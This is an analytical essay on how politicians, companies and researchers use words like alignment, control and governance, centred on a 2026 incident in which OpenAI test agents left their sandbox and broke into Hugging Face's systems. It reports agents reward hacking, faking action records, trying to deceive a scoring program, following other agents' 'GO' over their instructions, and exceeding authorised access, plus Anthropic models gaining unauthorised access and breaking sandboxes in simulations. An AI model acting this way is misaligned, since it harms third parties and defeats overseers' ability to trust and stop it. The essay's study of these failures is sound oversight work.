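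Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the arrangement. The arrangement includes outside auditors, whose role the term "self-policing" understates, but the term is accurate about enforcement, because nobody outside a company can compel it to hire an auditor or act on the findings. The signatories wrote that it may make sense over time to turn the steps into law. One of them, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, said the same day that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

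### Misaligned AI as an adversary

Six days later, the speaker of the New York City Council, Julie Menin, opened a hearing on AI by attacking this approach. "The idea that artificial intelligence is going to self-regulate defies all reason," she said, according to a CNBC report that Ya Libnan (2026) republished. She evidently meant the companies rather than their models. The slip is easy to make because people use "AI" for both the industry and its products, but regulating a company requires different tools from restraining a machine.

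The hearing was closer to accountability in Bovens's sense than anything in the accord. Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath, the first three only after the council had threatened to subpoena them. Menin questioned them about legal liability when a model causes serious financial harm or death. She was unhappy with the answers and said that no company present could quantify the risk of a catastrophe. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI sent nobody despite a subpoena, and Menin said the council would go to court. A forum that has to sue to make a company attend has fairly weak powers, but a voluntary accord doesn't provide that option.

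Former employees of AI companies used other words from the list. Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic, thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI on the current path. Daniel Kokotajlo asked for more transparency and slower development. When Menin asked how to balance developing frontier models with the race against China, Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, replied that China was "not our only potential adversary". He said misaligned AI was everyone's adversary and might one day be more powerful than China.

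Turner answered a question about rivalry between countries with a claim about machines. This was probably good tactics, since many politicians already know what to do about an adversary. It also exposes the race's assumption that building the system first means winning, which is wrong if a misaligned system would act against whoever built it.

But "adversary" suits only one sense of misalignment, which Jha and colleagues would place under takeover avoidance. A model that invents a fact about a loan applicant is also misaligned, in the sense OpenAI used for InstructGPT, but it is not an adversary. A council member who heard only Turner's warning might look for a machine with hostile plans and overlook the travel agent, which was only trying to be helpful. His warning also depends on how likely such a powerful system is to be misaligned, which he put at a "reasonably high chance". That leaves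 plenty of room for disagreement.

### Control of AI and control over AI

Menin's question and Turner's answer concern two different things that people call control. Control of AI means being able to restrain a system, while control over AI means that a particular company or country holds the technology. Either can exist without much of the other. Suppose an American company keeps a powerful model safe from Chinese spies, but its engineers cannot reliably shut the model down. The US has control over the model, because no rival has it, but nobody has control of it. Now suppose the model always stops when its user tells it to, but a thief sells copies to every army in the world. Each army has control of its own copy, but the US no longer has exclusive control over the technology.

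Politicians move quite freely between control over AI and control of AI. The Associated Press reported that Representative Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked at a House subcommittee roundtable in April 2026 whether "in this AI race, we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". The race is about control over AI, because it concerns who gets there first. The destruction is about control of AI, because the winner could be among those destroyed. Crane saw that pursuing the first kind of control could mean losing the second.

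On 29 September, by contrast, Trump rejected calls for guardrails on AI, according to an earlier version of the Associated Press (2026) report on the accord. "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot," he said. The proposed guardrails were mainly a response to AI agents that had gone rogue. Trump answered that worry about whether people can control AI with a claim about which country controls it, though America's lead doesn't make an American model any easier to stop.

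A better argument for Trump's position is that if China would build the same systems without restraint, American caution might just hand the lead to a less careful developer. People would then have less control of the most capable systems, and a different country would hold them. But this argument is strongest when the race is close. A country with a large lead has time to stop and test its models, so Trump's second clause is arguably a reason for guardrails.

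In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, part of the annual defence act, Congress gave a Pentagon steering committee duties that include overriding AI through technical, policy or other "operational controls". The committee must also analyse how adversaries might use advanced AI and develop ways to defend against it. It is reasonable to give one committee both jobs, because an army needs to control its own systems and protect itself from everyone else's. But it would be a problem if the committee reported progress on one job as progress on the other.

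Senator Elizabeth Warren came close to this in December 2026, when she concluded that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could not be trusted without regulation. She had questioned him at a hearing prompted by fears that powerful chips could reach Beijing, and her case was about control over the technology. AP reported it as an example of why tech billionaires can't police themselves. Whether they can is also the central dispute about the accord's controls on models. Evidence that a company might lose its chips to a rival bears on whether it deserves trust in general, but very little on whether its engineers can stop a rogue agent.

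### Whether a shared word means a shared aim

To test whether people mean the same thing by a word, we can ask whether they would accept the same system. At the April roundtable, Representative John McGuire, a Republican from Virginia, worried that an AI system might reach its own conclusion about what was moral and prevent American forces from taking lethal action. Crane worried about destruction. Both feared machines that people could not command, and both would probably say they wanted AI under human control.

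If a developer trains a military model to refuse orders that would kill civilians unlawfully, a general who gives such an order has less control of the model. Somebody who fears destructive machines might see the refusal as a safeguard, while somebody with McGuire's worry would want to know who decided that the machine could refuse. Both use the word "control", but they haven't settled whether it means obedience to a commander or protection for everyone else. Better alignment would not settle this, because they disagree about what the model should be aligned to.

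By December, the dispute had moved towards legislation, and a politician who promised to "regulate AI" could have meant either of two sets of measures. Democrats were about to take over Congress, and some sceptical Republicans had joined them in proposals to slow AI development. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. The ideas under discussion included transparency rules for high-risk models and a "kill switch" that would let certain companies stop their own systems after a breach. In its March 2026 framework, the White House had instead asked Congress to protect children and intellectual property, limit electricity costs, counter censorship and educate the public about AI.

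"Kill switch" is a more specific term than "control" because people can say what a kill switch would do. Under the proposal, the company would hold the switch, so it would help with a runaway agent but not with a company that refuses to switch off a profitable one. It would not satisfy Sanders, who said on the Senate floor that leading experts believe "we cannot control" the technology, and who wants superintelligence banned. It might satisfy Crane, and McGuire would have reason to object only if a company could switch off a weapon during a battle. Legislators with different fears can still vote for the same switch, as long as the bill specifies who holds it and when they have to use it.

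## Which words AI companies choose

AI companies need more precise definitions than diplomats do, because they have to turn each word into work for a particular team. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI described three safeguards for its models: monitoring, which detects worrying behaviour; alignment, which makes harmful or unauthorised actions less likely; and security, which limits what a model can reach. Anthropic divides its priorities into security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy.

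Neither list includes "control", and the two companies mean different things by "security". In its list, Anthropic defines it as preventing theft, sabotage or manipulation of its models, which is mostly control over AI. OpenAI uses it to mean restraining the model, which is control of AI.

### Definitions in the companies' documents

Anthropic defines alignment as ensuring that its models don't cause harm on their own and "consistently behave in line with our Constitution", a document that sets out how its model Claude should act. Outsiders can therefore compare the model's conduct with the text. But Anthropic wrote the text, and the forty colleagues in the travel case would have to rely on the company having thought of people like them. This definition is mainly about how models behave, whereas the older *Anthropic core views on AI safety* described the technical alignment problem as a danger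 from systems that greatly outperform human experts and pursue goals that conflict with our interests.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, takes its definition of loss of control largely from the EU code. OpenAI adds cases in which a model evades its developer's or user's controls, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The agent that cancelled a week of hotel bookings might fall outside this definition, since it stole nothing and nobody had tried to stop it. The framework also covers only severe harm, on about the same scale as California's law.

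OpenAI grades the risk of losing control of a model in three tiers, which it calls exploratory, based on what the model can do. A second-tier model matches a human expert on complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, even by people who monitor its chain of thought. At the third tier, monitoring can no longer rule out that the model is evading human control. OpenAI therefore judges how close it is to losing control partly by how much transparency it has lost.

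"Governance" in the framework's title mostly means legal compliance. OpenAI wrote the framework to explain how its practices meet California's transparency law and the EU code. The company keeps its own approach to severe risks in a separate Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability, and during development too for a model with "Critical" capability. Both documents are governance in Dafoe's descriptive sense, but OpenAI uses the word only for the one that regulators require.

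| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Makes harmful or unauthorised actions less likely (August 2026) | Models cause no harm on their own and follow the company's constitution (2026) |
| Control | People can reliably direct, modify and shut down a model (May 2026, implied by its definition of loss of control) | Containment and monitoring, which catch dangerous actions (August 2026) |
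| Governance | Processes for meeting legal duties (May 2026) | Under "policy", a way for governments to manage AI risks across the industry (2026) |
| Disclosure | Model reports, system cards and incidents that the law makes reportable (May 2026) | Redacted risk reports and accounts of incidents (August 2026) |
| Internal review | Safety Advisory Group, under a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board (November 2026) | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some directors, in high-risk cases (2025) |

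According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), internal councils at Google DeepMind review the company's response when a model reaches an alert threshold. So at all three companies, the first people to judge whether a risk is acceptable belong to the organisation that wants to release the model.

### Whether containment must come first

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has argued that containment has to come before alignment, because nobody can steer a system they cannot control. OpenAI varies its emphasis with the stage of a model's development. In training, when the company is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on monitoring and on sandboxes (sealed computing environments), and it now trains frontier models without live internet access. As a model gains wider access, alignment and the controls in the surrounding software become more important, according to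 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). This approach makes sense for a company that sells AI agents, because an agent needs internet access for tasks such as booking a flight. Containment therefore has to loosen before the agent is useful, and other safeguards then have to prevent harm.

Suleyman seems right that containment should come before alignment. A laboratory that isn't sure what goals its model has should contain the model before trying to find out. But coming first doesn't make containment more important than alignment in the long run.

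OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have since argued that alignment isn't enough either. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports their view that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. This is plausible if control includes knowing when to intervene, because a stop button is little help to people who can't tell whether to press it. They propose shared industry standards that limit how far AI may exceed human abilities, with society deciding the limit. Before its models passed a threshold, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The test for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

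OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the words that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that gives each correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. Better models score lower. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that the measure doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still build a much more capable agent. Altman and Brockman also left open who would enforce the limits.

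### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from industries where a mistake can kill people. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applied the idea to training, before deployment. The company wants developers to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability makes it harder to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

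The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines that combine alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment training, developers would stop rewarding models for cheating on their tasks. They would also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and block a run that crosses a set threshold. To improve containment, they would have partly trained versions of the model try to break out of the sandbox. A live monitor would alert someone on call and could pause a run automatically. Developers would store records of agents' actions where nobody can edit them.

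OpenAI also says that the automated programs that grade a model in training should not see its chain of thought. If a grader penalised written plans to cheat, the model might learn to cheat without writing them down. To keep the model's reasoning readable, OpenAI would therefore give up some information it could use to align the model.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes the part of OpenAI's proposal closest to accountability. Several senior people, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run. The managers responsible for the run would answer for the safety case and any incident response in their performance reviews.

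Multiple vetoes help less than they appear to. If each of three reviewers had a 20 per cent chance of missing a serious flaw and they judged independently, all three would miss it only 0.8 per cent of the time. But they would read the same document and work for the same company, so if one missed a flaw, the others probably would too. Performance reviews are real consequences, but the forum that imposes them is the employer. The hotel's owner couldn't ask for anything under this arrangement, and the guidelines wouldn't cover her case anyway, because they apply only to reinforcement learning, not deployment.

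### Anthropic's dropped pledge and its later pauses

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise. According to Security Careers Help's *Anthropic abandons core AI safety promise*, which relies on TIME's account, Anthropic now promises to be more transparent about risks and to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and will delay development only if it considers itself the leader in AI and believes the risk of catastrophe is significant.

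If every company adopted this rule and judged its own position correctly, only the leader would ever have to delay, and in a close race perhaps nobody would. The argument for the change is the one people make about China, applied to rival companies. It is a serious argument, but a promise to pause matters most when it is hard to keep. Outsiders could have held Anthropic to the old promise by asking whether it had the safeguards. Under the new rule, Anthropic also decides whether it is ahead. More disclosure doesn't make up for that, because disclosing a risk doesn't commit anyone to act on it.

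Anthropic still paused some work later that year, after weakening its pledge, although the decision was entirely its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes its response to incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The company paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks. It had already moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

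Anthropic blamed the incidents on a failure of operational security and two failures of alignment: the models may have explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. The company says containment and monitoring can catch dangerous actions but "don't address why the model took such actions in the first place".

Anthropic studied the cause by training a model on 80 real training environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own rewards. Before this training, the model did nothing as bad, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. Anthropic does not claim that cheating in training is the only cause of misalignment, or even of these incidents.

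Some of what Anthropic describes as work on alignment looks more like governance. By spring 2026, it was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze changes for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use for longer. Deciding who may dismiss a warning is a job for managers. If Anthropic's explanation is right, a model can learn bad behaviour because of a poor office procedure.

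### Evaluators inside the companies

A few weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace across the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI now speeds up the development of AI, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable and just as misaligned. He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders to confirm that they have, but he doesn't want companies to stop training models.

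Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development, and their governments would seek similar agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. According to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reactions to the essay ranged from dismissing it as a marketing ploy before Anthropic's share offering to objecting that its proposal falls far short of the halt the world needs.

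Amodei says in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* that embedded evaluators would check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison is generous because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, unlike a bank, which doesn't choose its regulator.

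By October, six employees of METR had equipment, office space and access to internal systems at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. Other evaluators get less, and at the lowest of three levels of access they need the company's approval to publish.

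OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November, after Altman had pledged to match Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of the pledge. One of the evaluators, Apollo Research, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against the company. OpenAI may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

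Like most auditors, these evaluators can judge a company but can't punish it or stop a training run. The only consequence they can cause on their own is bad publicity, which depends on how much they are allowed to publish.

Amodei (2026) therefore turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, as well as speed limits on AI that improves itself and a slower pace at the frontier. He also wrote that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back. On this view, alignment, transparency and governance are all means to control, which is close to the claim that they describe one problem.

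It also assumes that careful companies can succeed. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. If nobody yet knows how to align a much more capable system, even a well-run company might fail.

### Alignment and governance as products

Alignment is also something customers pay for. Anthropic's alignment researchers train Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and work on the ideal personality for an assistant. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment. It wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes her from the Wall Street Journal in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* and notes that Altman treated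 this as a normal decision about a product that wouldn't have been good for users.

Altman's description is probably accurate. That is partly good news, because a company that loses customers when its agents lie has a reason to make them honest. But it also means we can infer little from the decision about what OpenAI would do with a misaligned model that customers liked.

"AI governance" also refers to a kind of business software. IBM sells watsonx.governance, which helps a company keep a register of its AI systems, watch them for errors and bias, and prepare documents for regulators. A register like this might have shown the company in the travel case that its agent could open the personnel folder. The software can help the buyer follow the rules that apply to it, but no vendor can tell the buyer who should make those rules or whether they are fair to the forty colleagues.

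### The charge of safetywashing

Some critics accuse companies and researchers of "safetywashing", or presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. The main evidence comes from *Safetywashing* (2024), in which Richard Ren and colleagues combined each language model's results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, then checked how closely this score tracked the results of safety tests. The correlation was strong for many safety tests, including a popular one for truthfulness, so a laboratory could have improved its results on them by training a bigger model and doing nothing about safety. More capable models did worse on other safety tests, for example because they knew more that would help someone make weapons.

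The paper's method is still useful, but those models and many of the tests are now out of date, so its results can't show how much of today's reported progress is safetywashing.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, makes a related complaint about secrecy. The institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* quotes her criticism that Anthropic gave no false-positive rates for its security claims and no comparison with existing tools. She says keeping the model from the public supports the company's "safety first" image while stopping experts from checking the claims. Henry Ajder, also quoted in the piece, thought the claims looked substantial. Both could be right, because limiting access to a dangerous model can be justified and also benefit the company.

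The companies' best reply to the charge of safetywashing is that a more useful system often behaves better too. A travel agent that understands company policy will break it by mistake less often, and the forty colleagues benefit whether the improvement came from safety research or from a larger model. This seems right, so a correlation between capability and safety is not a problem in itself. It becomes one when a company claims credit for safety work it didn't do, or when a funder concludes that nobody needs to do safety work.

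One way to tell the two apart is to subtract the improvement that capability alone would predict. Suppose earlier models gained half a point on an honesty test for every point of capability. If a new model is 20 points more capable and 10 points more honest, the company has no evidence that its safety work achieved anything. If the model is 16 points more honest, safety work is one possible explanation for the extra six. A better method is to compare two versions of the same model that differ only in the training being studied. Anthropic's experiment with the 80 flawed environments came close to this. It suggests that behaviour can get much worse for reasons other than a change in general ability, although Anthropic ran the test itself and relied on simulations.

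It would also help to look at good behaviour that customers don't want. The employee in the travel case was probably pleased with an agent that found her passport number and bought the ticket. If the developer's next model asked her for the number instead of searching the personnel folder, she might well find it more annoying. That improvement would be hard to explain as a by-product of making the agent more useful to her.

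## One incident described as five kinds of failure

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share models, data and code. OpenAI, outside researchers and US senators have since explained the break-in as a failure of alignment, control, governance, transparency or accountability. Each explanation gives a different cause and implies a different remedy.

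### What happened and who knew

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. Each task gives an agent a program with a particular flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". According to OpenAI's *Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents were supposed to work in isolated sandboxes, without the safeguards on the company's public products, so that the results would show the models' full capabilities. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of these were probably impossible.

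OpenAI gave access to three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them, which were supposed to work separately, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

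Many agents soon worked out their flags by a shortcut. They believed the scoring program would read the record of their work and fail them for using the shortcut, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive the program. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program never made the check they expected, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

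| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and a team at OpenAI notices some of this |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds an intrusion in an internal service, repairs the service and resumes testing |
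| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts them off on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an autonomous agent, without knowing whose |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates a new alert, begins stopping the tests and tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

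Hugging Face had already gone to the police by then, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

### Agents that knew and went on

Wijk and colleagues call the break-in a misalignment incident. The instructions made clear that an agent should use only the specified flaw. Agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would help the other agents. Of 533 agents already using the message board before the attack, over 90 per cent quickly took part.

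OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that reasoned it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", but carried on after another agent posted the word "GO", which it took for authorisation. Some agents refused, but Platformer reported that investigators searching the transcripts found only three to six agents that even briefly considered alerting a human.

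This is a clearer case of misalignment than the travel agent's search for a passport number. Under Christiano's definition, an agent that misunderstands what its operator wants can still be aligned, but these agents often understood and did something else. Establishing this required access to their reasoning. In July, before the investigators had published, Fortune wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". The article quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who had worked from the traces the agents left and thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

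The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out, which weakens their evidence.

On this description, the cause is what the agents learned in training. OpenAI found that during one of the research model's training runs, agents increasingly probed systems they should not have touched, and sometimes earned rewards by doing so. The remedy is to reward agents for stopping when a task is broken and teach them to distrust instructions from strangers.

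If this worked perfectly, it would have prevented the break-in, but with so many agents it has to work extremely well. Suppose one agent in 1,000 would start an attack when stuck. Among 10,000 agents, about ten would do so. If better training made such agents a hundred times rarer, the chance that at least one of the 10,000 would start an attack would still be

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5 per cent.

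One might be enough, because the others tended to follow. Training therefore also has to produce agents that refuse to join.

### Containment, monitoring and the alert of 27 June

In its technical report, OpenAI accepts that the agents were misaligned, but it also draws separate lessons about security. Described as a security failure, the break-in happened because the sandbox had a way out and nobody was watching the agents' reasoning. OpenAI has since tightened its sandboxes and extended chain-of-thought monitoring to tests and training in which its more capable models use tools. The people on call are expected to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

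OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but it was probably an easy test, because the company had improved its reviews after seeing this kind of behaviour. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. A tool raised one on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, but the run continued.

Whether OpenAI lost control depends on the definition. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, places this and two other incidents at Level 2 of its loss-of-control scale. Bengio and colleagues' definition requires that people have no clear way to regain control, but OpenAI stopped the tests once it decided to. Its repairs in early July kept the agents off the internet for only a few days, so for a while the company could stop its agents but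 couldn't reliably constrain them. This situation comes closer to the EU code's definition.

A sandbox that held would have protected Hugging Face, but the agents would have been just as likely to try to cheat. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

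One of OpenAI's findings is hard to assign to either alignment or control. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. OpenAI lists the lack of these instructions and software as a gap in its safeguards. But an instruction to stay within bounds changes an agent's behavior without restricting what it can do, so that part of the safeguard is a form of alignment.

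### Who could have stopped the test

The table of dates also suggests a failure of governance inside the company. A team saw agents using the message board and the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the outage in July did not know about the board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents the technical report mainly as a record of such missed warnings. OpenAI concedes that weaknesses in how it escalated warnings contributed to the incident. It promises clearer rules on when to raise a concern, who must respond and who can stop a run.

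A rule to halt any run with unexplained internet access could have stopped the agents more than six weeks before the break-in, if staff had followed it. This looks like the easiest remedy to put in place. It might also have improved the agents' behaviour, because OpenAI says some of the agents that rebuilt the message board in July had trained while the earlier board was in use. But it would not have removed whatever the agents had already learned, so a later test might have gone wrong in some other way.

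In Washington, governance meant rules imposed on companies from outside. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September, the day after six companies signed the White House accord. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reported that Andy Kim, a Democrat, said voluntary measures were not enough to protect critical infrastructure and urged Congress to act faster on AI controls. Richard Blumenthal, another Democrat, called the accord unenforceable because companies could choose to stop being "morally bound".

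Even an enforceable promise would have prevented the break-in only if it had required the right thing. A law requiring OpenAI to have a security team and a sandbox would have changed nothing, because OpenAI already had both. Kim's call for speed also leaves open what a rule should require. Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds made a slightly more specific request in November, for strong security standards for autonomous agents (*US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences*, 2026).

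*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the argument about China came up here too, from Joni Ernst, a Republican. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that a government that restricts the internet so severely would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. This dispute matters for a general slowdown, but much less for a rule about who can stop a test.

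### Information that nobody was reading

METR's president, Chris Painter, instead told the senators he wanted companies and the federal government to tell the public more about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work and when agents misbehave. His written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), calls it critical that policymakers have reliable, factual information about what people have observed. Kim worried that many incidents never become public. When the subcommittee's Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, opened his inquiry earlier that month, he wrote that Americans "deserve to know the details" (Solender and Curi, 2026, *Scoop*).

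On this description, the problem is that warnings don't reach the people who could use them. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers look for the root causes of the worst ones. The facts were published in August, too late to prevent the break-in in July. A duty to report the unauthorised internet access in May might have limited the damage by putting other companies on guard, but someone at OpenAI would first have had to realise that it was worth reporting. As late as 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

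The agents were surprisingly transparent about the cheating, which they discussed openly in their written reasoning. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked records of actions, but the agents showed no sign of disguising their reasoning, apparently because they thought the scoring program wouldn't look at it. OpenAI could have monitored this reasoning but did not do so on these tests, so making it more readable would have made no difference.

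Future investigators may be able to understand less of what AI systems write. At the hearing, Gallego asked Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form people could no longer clearly interpret. He replied, "Minus 12 months," because researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English.

### Hawley's proposal and a model nobody sold

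Hawley's remedy was liability. "If you break it, you pay for it," he told the hearing. On this view, OpenAI was careless because it did not expect to pay, and he predicted that liability would make companies more careful about how they train their agents.

His slogan is stricter than his bill. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes his plan to make companies liable when they design agents "in a reckless fashion", and users liable when they deploy them recklessly. The slogan would make OpenAI pay because its agents did the damage, but under the bill Hugging Face would presumably have to show that OpenAI had been reckless. OpenAI could answer that it had tested the sandbox and could not have known about its flaws. The decision of 27 June would then be the most important fact in the case.

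Ordinary product liability doesn't fit the incident well. Hawley compares AI companies with other manufacturers, but the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that nobody had bought. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that lawyers think product liability would apply only if the system counts as a product, while a negligence claim would depend on whether the company took reasonable precautions. At the hearing, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, recommended strict liability for agents that cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure, but nobody has reported an injury from this incident.

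The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California. The group asked only for an order forbidding the company and its agents to enter other people's systems without permission, not for money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Hawley said he had invited Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to the hearing and Altman had declined. The senators questioned experts on the incident instead.

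Liability alone would only have punished this break-in. Clear liability rules beforehand might have made OpenAI more careful, though the company already had good reasons to avoid a public scandal and still let the test continue.

### Whether the fault lay in the agents or the company

| Description | Cause | Remedy | What the remedy alone would have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Agents learned to cheat and to follow one another | Training to stop and to refuse | Prevented the break-in, if it worked on almost every agent |
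| Control | A way out of the sandbox, and no monitor on the tests | Stronger isolation and monitoring | Prevented or limited it, if staff acted on alerts |
| Governance | Nobody with authority connected the warnings | Rules on who must stop a run, set by the company or by law | Prevented this break-in, but not the agents' willingness to cheat |
| Transparency | Warnings did not reach people who could use them | Public reports of incidents | Limited it at most |
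| Accountability | The company did not expect to pay for the damage | Liability | Punished it, and perhaps deterred the next one |

These descriptions are mostly compatible as accounts of what caused the break-in. The break-in required agents that would attack, a sandbox they could leave and staff who let the test go on. If any one of these had been missing, it would probably not have happened that July. OpenAI itself names both misalignment and missing safeguards.

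The descriptions conflict when people use them to assign blame. OpenAI's technical report attributes the misaligned behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", which makes it sound like bad luck. But OpenAI chose the tasks, rewarded some of the cheating in training, ran the tests without its usual safeguards and decided on 27 June not to stop. METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies. The agents' misalignment helps to explain the break-in, but it doesn't excuse the company. On the panel that Keith reports, Aaron Rieke, a former official of the Federal Trade Commission, said that lawyers will pursue the company rather than the model.

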